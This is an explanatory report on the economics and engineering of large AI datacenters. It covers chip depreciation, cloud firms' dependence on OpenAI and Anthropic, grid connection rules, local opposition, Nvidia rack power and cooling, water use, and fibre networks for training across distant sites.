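A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, rather than subtracting the full price from its profit in the first year. Accountants call this depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense, which raises reported profit.

Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the technical infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet generally expects to use for six years. That comes to about $33.4 billion, a slight overestimate because it treats all capital expenditure as technical infrastructure.

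- Over six years: $33.4 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $5.6 billion a year
- Over three years: $33.4 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $11.1 billion a year

This is the cost of one quarter's purchases. A year of buying at the same rate would add about $22 billion to annual costs with a six-year life and $45 billion with a three-year life. By comparison, Alphabet's net income for the third quarter was $26.2 billion. Alphabet pays for the servers when it buys them in either case, so a shorter life would change its reported profits but not its free cash flow. With a shorter life, Alphabet would also have to buy replacements sooner.

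Critics including Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argue that cloud companies overestimate how long their chips will stay useful. The companies mostly assume five or six years, while the critics think three or four is more realistic. Nvidia releases faster chips every year or two, so an old chip may become a poor use of space and electricity long before it breaks.

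FactSet found that the market evidence so far favours the companies. Second-hand prices and rental rates had held up well for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which were three to six years old. If chips became worthless after three years, an A100 would sell or rent for very little.

But AI chips were scarce at the time of FactSet's analysis, and FactSet acknowledges that the scarcity supported prices. People who can't get a new chip will pay for an old one, so those prices are weak evidence of what old chips would be worth if new ones were easy to buy. The critics could still be right about chips bought in 2026, especially if several very large campuses open at the same time and demand grows more slowly than expected.

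Limited electricity could also shorten a chip's useful life. If computing per megawatt keeps rising by about 40% a year, as it has at record-sized sites, a new chip will do about 2.7 times as much work per unit of power as a three-year-old one. An owner whose site is full and who can't get more power might replace old chips that still work, or move them somewhere with spare electricity.

Chips and other computing equipment now make up about 60% of the five companies' datacenter capex, up from 43% in 2022. Buildings and their leases last much longer than the chips. A company with a 15-year lease and six-year chips must either spend billions more to replace the chips at least twice during the lease or pay rent on a building full of obsolete ones.

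### Depending on OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of this spending relies on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. FactSet found that dependence on them was a concern across the five companies. Both labs have signed very large contracts that they can honour only if their sales keep growing or investors keep funding them.

Mint reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay Google Cloud $114.5 billion through 2033. That equals about a fifth of Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts, which was $560.8 billion in September. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $56 billion on acquisitions and private investments. Its two main acquisitions cost about $35 billion, so roughly $21 billion went to private investments, which Mint says were mostly Anthropic shares.

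Some of the money Alphabet invests in Anthropic can return to Alphabet as cloud revenue. The revenue is still real, since Anthropic has many paying customers and uses the chips to serve them. But if Anthropic got into trouble, Alphabet could lose a customer and much of the value of its investment at the same time.

The backlog also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a computing company that Alphabet created with Blackstone and partly owns. El Espectador notes that this contract accounted for more than a third of the backlog's growth in the third quarter. Alphabet has also promised Crux AI up to $10 billion of guarantees, so the contract is weaker evidence of outside demand than one with an unrelated company would be.

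Companies with spare capacity may be able to rent it out. FactSet says SpaceX, and reportedly Meta, have moved to rent out their computers, though contracts that can be ended at short notice could make that income less dependable. For now, a cloud company that lost a large customer could probably find others. That would be much harder if OpenAI or Anthropic ran short of money because demand for AI had fallen, since every cloud company would then be looking for new customers at once.

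Oracle is the most exposed because it has promised to build a huge amount of capacity for OpenAI and doesn't have a business the size of Google's or Amazon's to fall back on. The leases it has signed but not started run for 15 to 19 years and add up to almost three times its planned capex for the financial year ending in May 2027.

On 9 July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, citing rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating, and many pension funds and insurers limit how much lower-rated debt they hold. Another cut would probably force some of them to sell Oracle's debt, and Oracle would have to pay more to borrow. Moody's, another agency, rated Oracle one step higher but had warned that it might cut the rating too.

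The downgrade also affects investors who don't own Oracle's bonds. PIMCO and the other lenders in Michigan depend on Oracle's rent, so their bonds become riskier when Oracle's credit weakens. Oracle said in November that it had finished raising the money for its infrastructure deal with OpenAI, but it will still owe rent on the buildings into the 2040s.

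## Electricity, racks and cooling

A finished building earns no rent until it has electricity, and a grid connection can take years longer than the construction.

### From the power line to the chip

Electric power is voltage multiplied by current, and a wire's heat losses rise with the square of the current. Grid companies therefore move large amounts of power at very high voltage. A 345,000-volt line can deliver 1 GW with about 1,700 amperes in each of its three wires. The chips, however, need roughly one volt and an enormous current. Most of the electrical equipment on a campus lowers the voltage in stages, as close to the chips as possible.

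A substation takes power from the transmission line, and its transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Underground cables carry the power to the buildings. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has 120 miles of these cables, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. Smaller transformers near each building lower the voltage to a few hundred volts.

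In most datacenters the power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that takes over the moment the grid fails. The batteries last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Inside the rack, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and small circuits beside each chip make the last step down to about one volt.

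Every conversion wastes some energy, and cooling also uses energy. Nvidia estimates that conversion, distribution and cooling take about 30% of the energy before it can do any work in the GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells). A site with a PUE of 1.2 uses only 17% of its power outside the computing hardware. Nvidia's figure is higher partly because it includes losses on the grid and inside the rack, which PUE leaves out.

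### Waiting for the grid

Before a utility connects a large datacenter campus, its engineers model whether the region's lines and power plants could handle the extra load on a very hot day with a major line or plant out of service. If not, the utility has to build new equipment, and someone has to agree to pay for it. When one applicant drops out, the engineers may have to redo the studies for others who wanted the same capacity.

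US regulators also blame speculative and duplicate requests, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). A developer can apply in several places and build in only one, but utilities have to study every request. The number of real projects has grown too. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted 23.1 GW of datacenter IT capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025, including 15.9 GW in the US.

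On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. A large load here generally means a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. The operators had 60 days to respond, and 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation. FERC wants faster studies, clear rules on who pays for upgrades, new services for customers who can reduce their demand, and better rules for sites with power plants on or near them.

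FERC aims to have grid operators handle connection requests within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. In return, datacenters might have to bring their own power or cut their demand when the grid is under stress, and would pay for the upgrades they need. Even if grid operators meet that target, a datacenter may have to wait for a new line or transformer.

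The orders also don't cover three of the five largest operating campuses: Colossus 2, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta. Abilene is on the separate Texas grid, which covers most of the state and is largely outside FERC's control. Colossus 2, in Memphis, and Fairwater Atlanta are in parts of the South that have no regional grid operator.

PJM, the largest of the six operators, serves 67 million customers in 13 states. It wanted to be able to cut power to large customers who had not arranged matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of that plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. Federal regulators can therefore speed up the connection process, but they and the states share control over who gets power.

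### Generating power on site

A gas plant on the campus can power the first buildings until the utility finishes the grid connection, and can serve as backup afterwards. Crusoe built one at Abilene. But a gas plant needs a pipeline, an air-pollution permit and turbines, and turbine makers have long waiting lists. The pipeline became the obstacle at the Stargate site in New Mexico.

A campus that runs entirely on its own power plant also needs spare turbines. A regional grid has hundreds of generators and can lose one without customers noticing, but a campus that needs 300 MW and has only six 50 MW turbines loses a sixth of its power whenever one stops.

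Most developers therefore want a grid connection as well, and have to agree with the grid operator on its size. Suppose a campus uses 500 MW and generates 400 MW itself. It normally needs only 100 MW from the grid, but if its power plant fails, it will need all 500 MW unless it turns off computers. A cautious grid operator would reserve the full 500 MW, and the campus would have to wait until that much capacity was available.

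FERC has ordered PJM to offer other choices to customers who share a site with a power plant and can limit what they take from the grid. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes three. Under "firm contract demand", the campus in this example could reserve 100 MW and agree never to take more. Under the non-firm version, it would get grid power only when there was some to spare. The third is an interim service that would provide non-firm power while the campus waited for grid upgrades. A lab that can pause a training run at short notice may therefore get power sooner than one that can't.

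Large datacenter companies also pay for a lot of wind and solar power. Arnold found that they accounted for 72% of the clean power that companies in the Americas contracted to buy in 2025. These contracts help finance new plants, often far from the datacenters, but they don't shorten the wait for a grid connection. On a windless night, a campus uses power from whatever plants are running on its grid.

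### Local votes and a contested site in Ohio

Cities, counties and townships control zoning and many building permits, so they can stop even a project that already has land, money and a grid connection. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about datacenters. They favoured new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Voters had also favoured new limits in all six measures decided earlier in the year.

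Opponents of datacenters worry about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland. In an August poll by Heatmap, 75% of respondents opposed datacenter development in their community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Many of the measures cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 MW. That is enough to power about 180 Nvidia racks like those at Fairwater, and is about 3% of the IT power at Abilene. A company could still build an ordinary datacenter of moderate size, but not an AI campus. Even Project Clay, a small AI site at 60 MW, would exceed the cap.

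Sunbury, an Ohio city of fewer than 9,000 people, adopted one of these caps. Amazon had planned a $2 billion datacenter there, with construction starting in 2028 and property tax breaks that could have lasted more than 30 years. Residents campaigned to ban datacenters above 25 MW, and more than 78% of voters supported the ban. One organiser said it gave people more of a say in what happened in their community.

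*Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, describes the Amazon project as blocked, which could be premature. State laws often protect projects that already have approvals, so the result may depend on what Sunbury had approved before the vote. But Amazon was more than a year from starting construction and may not have had all the approvals it needed. Amazon could also move the project to another town.

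Opposition can succeed long before a vote. In Upper Sandusky, also in Ohio, Smartland Energy withdrew a zoning request for a $900 million datacenter after residents filled public meetings and challenged the approval process. The residents then put a 25 MW cap on the ballot with 229 valid signatures, 17 more than they needed, and more than 76% of voters backed it.

Statewide limits have been harder to pass than local ones. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause permits for datacenters of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reports that at least 21 Maine municipalities had adopted similar restrictions.

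Some cities have temporarily banned data centers to buy time. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its ban through June 2027. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reported that Memphis, home of the Colossus sites, also has a pause and is working on permanent rules. These rules mostly affect new projects. By making new sites scarcer, they could raise the value of campuses that already have permits and power, which would help the companies that built first.

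### Inside an Nvidia rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that is 2.24 metres tall and 60 cm wide and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, it has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs) that prepare data and give the GPUs instructions. Nine trays of switches, which pass data between the GPUs, sit between the upper ten compute trays and the lower eight.

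Nvidia calls the connection between the GPUs NVLink. Each switch tray has two switches, for a total of 18 in the rack, and each switch has 72 ports. Every GPU has one link to every switch, so data can go from any GPU to any other through a single switch. The 18 links give each GPU 1.8 terabytes per second, or about 130 terabytes per second across all 72 GPUs.

NVLink is 18 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet, a common type of network link, when both are measured in one direction. Nvidia (2024) gives the figure as 36 times because it counts data going both ways for NVLink (1.8 terabytes per second) but only one way for Ethernet. The extra speed is a large advantage for a model too big for one chip, because its GPUs have to exchange partial results many times for each word they produce.

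The links run through more than 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack. Copper avoids the need for parts that use a lot of power to turn electrical signals into light and back, but very fast signals fade after a metre or two. Nvidia therefore had to pack the GPUs tightly together, which concentrates so much heat that air can't cool them. It also had to add more than 45 kg of steel to the frame, partly because pushing all the connectors together takes about as much force as lifting 2.7 tonnes.

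Nvidia puts the rack's power use at about 120 kW, while Supermicro, which builds these racks, puts it at 125–135 kW. Microsoft allows about 140 kW per rack at Fairwater. Some of the difference is probably a safety margin, since a building has to be able to supply the most a rack could use.

Eight power shelves, each with six 5.5 kW power supplies, can deliver 264 kW in total, or 132 kW if half the shelves fail. The shelves feed the busbar, a thick metal strip at the back of the rack that the trays plug into. A 120 kW load draws 2,400 amperes at 50 volts, but the busbar is rated for only 1,400. This is enough because there are power shelves above and below the trays, so current enters from both ends and no single point carries all of it.

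### Newer racks and other companies' systems

Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and each GPU gets 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia lists the rack as in full production, and Goldstuck reported in *AWS re:Invent* that Amazon started offering servers based on it in December 2026. The rack's compute trays have no fans, whereas GB200 trays use air to cool their network cards and storage.

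A Vera Rubin rack needs roughly 1.6 times as much power as a GB200 rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a cooling capacity of 227 kW per rack. The busbar in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* can carry 5,000 amperes at 54 volts, or 270 kW. Computing capacity has grown faster than power, to about 3.5 times that of a GB200 rack. In 8-bit arithmetic, a GB200 rack equals about 180 H100s and a Vera Rubin rack about 640.

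Google and Amazon connect their own chips differently:

| System | AI chips connected | How they connect | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Through switches | Liquid, with some air |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Through switches | Liquid |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | Directly to neighbouring chips | Liquid |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 64 or 144 | Through switches | Air or liquid |

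The TPU 8t is Google's current chip for training. Google Cloud connects 9,600 of them in a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip links directly to six neighbours and the links at each edge wrap around to the opposite edge. This layout connects many more chips than an Nvidia rack does, without a switch between every pair, but data for a distant chip has to pass through others on the way. In a torus of 20 × 20 × 24 chips, for example, the two most distant chips would be 32 links apart.

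That suits calculations in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. It works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model that may be on any chip. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* cites these models as a reason for Trainium3's switches, which let every chip in the group reach every other.

SemiAnalysis describes an air-cooled version of the Trainium3 system and a larger, liquid-cooled one. The air-cooled version could go into many older datacenters that have no pipes for liquid cooling. Amazon expects to start running Trainium4 systems in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026).

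### How many chips a gigawatt can run

At 140 kW per rack, 1 GW of IT power is enough for about half a million GB200 chips:

- 1,000,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 7,140 racks
- 7,140 racks × 72 GPUs ≈ 514,000 GPUs

This leaves no power for storage, ordinary servers or the network between racks, so a real campus would have fewer chips. The first building at Abilene has roughly 50,000 chips and 103 MW of IT power, or about 485,000 chips per gigawatt.

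The number of Vera Rubin GPUs that a gigawatt can support depends heavily on the assumptions. Nvidia says 100 MW can support 40,000 GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt. Supermicro allows 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, or about 230,000 per gigawatt, but its 5 MW probably includes more of the cooling and other equipment. Nvidia's figure comes to 180 kW per rack, well below the 227 kW of cooling that Supermicro provides, so Nvidia seems to be relying on software to keep the racks from all running at full power at once.

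At Fairwater, Microsoft put the GPUs on two floors so that a rack could connect to racks above and below as well as beside it. This shortens the cables and reduces the delay between chips, but the upper floor has to support many rows of very heavy racks. The Wisconsin site has three buildings with 1.2 million square feet of space, 12,000 tonnes of structural steel and almost 47 miles of foundation piles. Storage and ordinary servers are in a separate building, where they don't take up space near the GPUs.

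### How liquid cooling works

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat. To remove 120 kW with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to push about ten cubic metres of air through the rack every second. Water could remove the same heat at about 2.9 litres a second, because a litre of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature.

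The coolant is usually treated water or a mixture of water and glycol. Pumps send it up a pipe at the back of the rack and into each tray, where it flows through fine channels in metal blocks, called cold plates, that sit directly on the chips. The warm coolant returns through a second pipe. The connectors on each tray seal automatically when a technician pulls the tray out, and sensors monitor for leaks.

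The warm coolant goes to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, heat passes through thin metal walls into a separate loop of water that serves the whole building. Because the two liquids don't mix, dirt from the building's pipes stays out of the tiny channels above the chips. Supermicro sells a 250 kW unit that fits inside a rack and a 1.3 MW unit that serves several racks.

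The building's loop then releases the heat outdoors. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes of hot water. It can only cool the water to slightly above the air temperature. If the chips need 20°C coolant on a 35°C day, the site also needs chillers, which are large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity.

Datacenters can run without chillers for most or all of the year if their chips tolerate warmer coolant. Vera Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, which is hotter than the outside air almost everywhere. At Fairwater Wisconsin, hot water flows to long rows of coolers on each side of the building. There, 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool the water before it returns. Microsoft also built a very large chiller plant for the site.

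### Where the water goes

A closed-loop cooling system reuses the same water. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says that filling the loop at Fairwater Atlanta took as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and that the water should last at least six years. At the Wisconsin datacenter, a closed loop cools more than 90% of capacity. The rest, which is for ordinary servers, uses outside air and needs water only on the hottest days.

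Sites use much more water if they cool by evaporation. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles through moving air and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. This works well in hot, dry weather and needs less electricity than a chiller. But each kilogram of water that evaporates carries away only about 2.4 million joules, so removing 1 MW of heat uses about 36,000 litres a day. A 600 MW site cooled this way would use as much water as Atlanta's first fill about every nine hours.

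Voters in one Kansas community banned new datacenters that use more than 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) of water a day. A datacenter cooled entirely by evaporation would reach that limit at around 11 MW. A closed-loop campus a hundred times bigger might stay below it, so the ban limits the method of cooling more than the size of the site.

A campus with closed-loop cooling still uses water indirectly if its electricity comes from plants that evaporate water, as many do. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers uses very roughly 0.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, and a nuclear plant about 2.5. A constant 1 GW supply would therefore use about 19 million litres of water a day if it came from gas, or 60 million if it came from nuclear. Wind and solar farms use almost none.

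A cooling tower at a 1 GW campus would evaporate about 36 million litres of water a day, and the power plant supplying the campus can use even more. Dry coolers and chillers can reduce water use at the campus, but they need extra electricity on hot days, which can increase water use at the plant. This could still be worthwhile for a town with a small water supply if the plant is somewhere with plenty of water.

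### Why the power use swings

During training, GPUs use a lot of power while calculating and much less while waiting to exchange results. Because they all work on the same step, their power use rises and falls together, sometimes within a fraction of a second.

Suppose 50,000 GPUs each use 500 watts less when they pause. If they all pause together, the site's demand drops by 25 MW. If they did unrelated work, most of the ups and downs would cancel out, and total demand would typically vary by only about 0.1 MW. This is why an ordinary cloud datacenter with thousands of customers has much steadier demand.

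Large, fast swings in power demand can make the voltage fluctuate for other customers and put stress on generators. They are harder to handle on a site with its own gas plant, because a few turbines have to absorb swings that a regional grid would spread over hundreds. Inference causes swings too, when many requests arrive at once.

Microsoft uses three remedies at Atlanta:

- **Extra work.** Software gives the GPUs additional calculations when activity drops, so that their power use stays up. It's cheap to install, but if the calculations aren't useful it wastes electricity.
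- **Power limits.** The GPUs keep their own power use within set thresholds. A limit that is too strict would slow down training.
- **Energy storage.** Batteries or similar devices charge when the GPUs pause and discharge when they start again, so the grid sees steadier demand without the wasted work.

Short pauses can require little energy storage. Covering a 25 MW drop for half a second takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, less than many home batteries hold, as long as the equipment can charge and discharge fast enough. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has about six times as much energy storage as the previous generation. A crashed training run is a bigger problem because demand may stay low for many minutes. The site then needs larger batteries or software that lowers the power gradually.

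Smoothing also lets a company install more chips. If racks average 110 kW but can reach 140 kW, a 1 GW site that has to plan for every rack peaking at once can hold about 7,100 racks. If storage and limits kept every rack at its average, the site could hold about 9,100, or 27% more. Nvidia advertises a gain of up to 30%, which would be a best case.

### Atlanta without the usual backup

Microsoft left out much of the normal backup equipment for the GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta. They have no on-site generators, no UPS and no dual-corded power, which gives each machine two separate supplies in case one fails. Microsoft says it chose the site for its reliable grid power.

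Microsoft describes the result as "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means power is available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of outages a year. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows almost nine hours. Microsoft therefore expects the grid alone to provide the higher reliability for the price of the lower one, but it says only that the site can achieve this and gives no record of actual outages.

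Going without backup power makes more sense for training than for a bank's database. After a power cut, a training run can restart from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. If the Atlanta site had four 13-minute outages a year and each cost another hour of lost work and restarting, the GPUs would lose about five hours, or less than 0.1% of the year. Generators and batteries for hundreds of megawatts would be expensive and take time to install, and they would prevent only that small loss. User requests can go to other sites if those have room.

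Generators also wouldn't prevent every outage. Abilene's long outages in its first winter came from faults in the site's own power and cooling equipment, not from the grid.

But without backup, Microsoft would have to slow or stop the GPUs at Atlanta when the grid is short of power. A campus with generators can switch to them and keep computing, if its permits allow.

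## Fibre networks inside and between sites

Microsoft has linked its Atlanta campus by fibre to Fairwater Wisconsin so that GPUs in the two states can share one training run. Data can cross three levels of network: the links within a rack, the network joining the racks in a building, and the long-distance fibre between sites. Each level has a longer delay and much less bandwidth (data carried per second) than the one before.

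| Network | Bandwidth per GPU, one way | Typical distance | Equipment | Main training traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 7,200 gigabits per second | Up to 2 metres | Copper cables, NVLink switches | Pieces of a single calculation |
| Within a building | 800 gigabits per second | Up to a few hundred metres | Optical fibre, Ethernet switches | Results from whole racks |
| Between sites | About 4 gigabits per second | Up to thousands of kilometres | Long-haul fibre, amplifiers | Combined results from a whole site |

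The ninefold drop at the edge of the rack is normal. *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training models over the internet, describes a nearly tenfold drop in ordinary clusters.

The figure for traffic between sites is much rougher. *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie, who said in 2025 that the company's AI network between datacenters supported up to 400 terabits per second. If 100,000 GPUs shared that equally, each would get 4 gigabits per second. Guthrie was describing the whole network, so the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta may have less.

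### How chips average their results

Each group of GPUs has its own copy of the model, and at the end of every training step the groups average their results. Suppose four groups calculate that one weight should change by +4, −2, +1 and +1. The average is +1, so all four add 1 to that weight. They do the same for every other weight, and there may be trillions.

An operation called all-reduce divides the work of combining the GPUs' numbers among the GPUs. With four GPUs, each collects the others' numbers for a different quarter of the weights, averages them with its own and sends the averages back. All the links then carry about the same amount of data, whereas sending everything to one central GPU would overload that GPU's connection.

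A GPU can't finish the step until it has all the averages, so one late transfer can leave every other GPU waiting. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) says a single step can involve many millions of transfers. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being late, a step with three million transfers would have a 95% chance of at least one delay. Engineers therefore worry more about the slowest transfers than about the average transfer time. They also have GPUs send finished results while still calculating the rest, so only long delays leave them waiting.

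### The network inside a building

Most racks are too far apart for copper cables, so small devices called transceivers turn the electrical signals into light, which travels through optical fibre. At Fairwater, Microsoft uses 800-gigabit Ethernet with two tiers of switches. The lower switches connect to the GPUs, and the upper switches connect the lower ones to each other.

Fairwater's two-storey halls allow shorter cables, which reduce delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, so removing 50 metres saves a quarter of a microsecond each time a signal crosses the cable. The savings add up because training involves a huge number of crossings. Shorter cables are also cheaper and can use shorter-range optical parts.

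Connecting 100,000 GPUs normally takes more than two tiers. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, explain how OpenAI, Microsoft and their suppliers avoided this. A current switch handles 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits. With half the ports on the lower switches facing the GPUs, even three tiers reach only 65,536 GPUs. The engineers instead split each 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit ones and built eight parallel networks, called planes. The same switch then has 512 ports:

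- Each lower switch connects to 256 GPUs and 256 upper switches.
- Each upper switch connects to 512 lower switches.
- 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs

Data passes through at most three switches, rather than five in a three-tier network. The design also needs a third fewer optical parts and two-fifths fewer switches for the same bandwidth.

Microsoft says a Fairwater site can put "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs on one network, which is more than this calculation allows. Microsoft could reach that number with larger switches, or by giving the lower switches fewer connections to the switches above them, which would reduce the bandwidth between distant racks.

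A conventional transfer follows one path, so with the links split it could use only one of the eight planes. The companies therefore developed Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths. Every packet carries its final memory address, so packets can arrive in any order. If one goes missing, the sender resends it and stops using that path until tests show that the path works.

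MRC routes around a failure in microseconds, while a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds. OpenAI uses it at Abilene and Fairwater. During one recent training run, engineers restarted four upper-tier switches without coordinating with the team running the job. A failed link between a GPU and its first switch used to crash the whole job, but now the GPU keeps running with an eighth less bandwidth. These accounts come from MRC's developers, but they describe real training runs. In one, Araujo and colleagues started a job on 75,000 GPUs without telling the network which links were broken. Within a couple of minutes, packet losses had fallen well below one per second for each network connection.

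Distance adds delay even between neighbouring buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster spread over several of them. The delay between two GPUs is 7 times longer when they are in different racks in the same zone of a building than when they share a rack, 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings. Bandwidth between buildings is also limited, so Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building, and only the data for averaging the copies has to travel between buildings.

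Google also uses optical switches. An Ethernet switch turns incoming light into electricity, reads each packet's address and turns the signal back into light. An optical circuit switch redirects the beam from one fibre to another, typically with tiny movable mirrors. This uses little power and works at any data rate, but moving the mirrors takes milliseconds, which is too slow to route packets individually, so the switch suits connections that stay the same for hours. An operator can also use it to replace a broken group of chips with a spare group without moving cables. Google trained the first Gemini model on groups of 4,096 chips, with each group sharing an optical switch, according to *Multicluster training*.

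### From Wisconsin to Atlanta

GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the two Fairwater sites roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart. Light in ordinary fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum:

- One way: 1,130 km ÷ 200,000 km per second ≈ 5.6 milliseconds
- Round trip: about 11.3 milliseconds

The real delay is longer because cables follow roads and railways, and equipment along the route adds a little more. Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, are about 1,000 km apart, and Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between them, about twice the straight-line figure. At the same ratio, a Fairwater round trip would take about 24 milliseconds. Hollow-core fibre, a newer type of cable that sends light through air instead of glass, would cut Fairwater's straight-line delay from 5.6 to 3.8 milliseconds each way.

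Microsoft built a second site so far away because it needed more land and power. It calls the network joining its AI sites the AI WAN (wide area network) and reserves it for AI work so that other traffic doesn't interfere. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for it, some newly built and some bought years ago for other purposes. The cable routes are probably far shorter, because the industry normally counts every strand separately. A 700-mile cable with 144 strands contains about 100,000 miles of fibre.

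Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, when Atlanta had been operating for about a month. But according to Microsoft (2026), equipment at the Wisconsin site did not come online until April 2026, and the site was fully operational in June, so the two sites could not have been training a model together when the link was announced. Microsoft's descriptions of the network also don't include a measured speed for a training run across both sites, so the best evidence on how well such training works comes from other companies' tests.

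### Which training tolerates the delay

The effect of a 5.6-millisecond delay depends on how engineers divide the work.

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual multiplications between GPUs, which then combine their results several times in every layer of the model. If the GPUs were at different sites, a model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer would send data between the sites 400 times for each small batch. At 5.6 milliseconds each, these exchanges would add 2.2 seconds per batch, and one training step can contain many small batches. Inside a rack, each exchange takes microseconds. Splitting a long text between GPUs, or spreading the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model across them, also requires frequent exchanges, so engineers keep all of this work within one site.

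**Pipeline parallelism** gives each site different layers of the model. A site sends its results for a small batch to the next site, and its GPUs work on other batches until the corrections come back. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes such a test system with 64 Huawei chips in three datacenters, far too few chips to represent a frontier run.

**Data parallelism** gives each site one or more complete copies of the model. The sites need to exchange updates only once per step. Steps took about 20 seconds in Meta's runs, so a 24-millisecond round trip would add about 0.1% to each step.

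With data parallelism, bandwidth is usually a bigger problem than delay. If a model has five trillion weights and the update for each weight takes two bytes, each site has to send 80 terabits per step. That takes 0.2 seconds at 400 terabits per second, but more than 13 minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

Some newer forms of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems, and the training process rewards the better answers. The copies don't have to exchange data while they write, and can send finished answers to the main site and collect new weights from time to time. Copies that write synthetic training data need even less contact. As companies use more of their computing for this kind of work, distance becomes less of an obstacle.

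### Experiments across distant sites

In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs in Oracle's cloud, first in one datacenter and then with the GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn. The two-site run reached over 96% of the single-site speed. To limit the slowdown, each site combined its own GPUs' updates, then exchanged the totals with the other site in small pieces while the GPUs continued calculating.

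A simulation by the fibre maker Corning gave a far worse result. In it, training a 175-billion-weight model on 8,192 H100s became about 26 times slower when the two sites were 1,000 km apart (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*). Older A100s slowed down only about fourfold, because they calculate more slowly and so spend less of their time waiting. The simulated sites exchanged updates layer by layer, so the delay between them recurred with each exchange. Hollow-core fibre reduced the slowdown for H100s to about 17 times.

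Papavasileiou and colleagues conclude that the best distance between sites is 10–100 km. That range may suit software that exchanges updates this way, but Nvidia's test shows that better software can make 1,000 km workable. The test doesn't show that the loss would stay at 4% with 100,000 GPUs, which would either finish each step sooner or need much larger batches of data.

Google DeepMind has tried exchanging much less data between sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over connections of only 2–5 gigabits per second. The training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have over the same kind of link.

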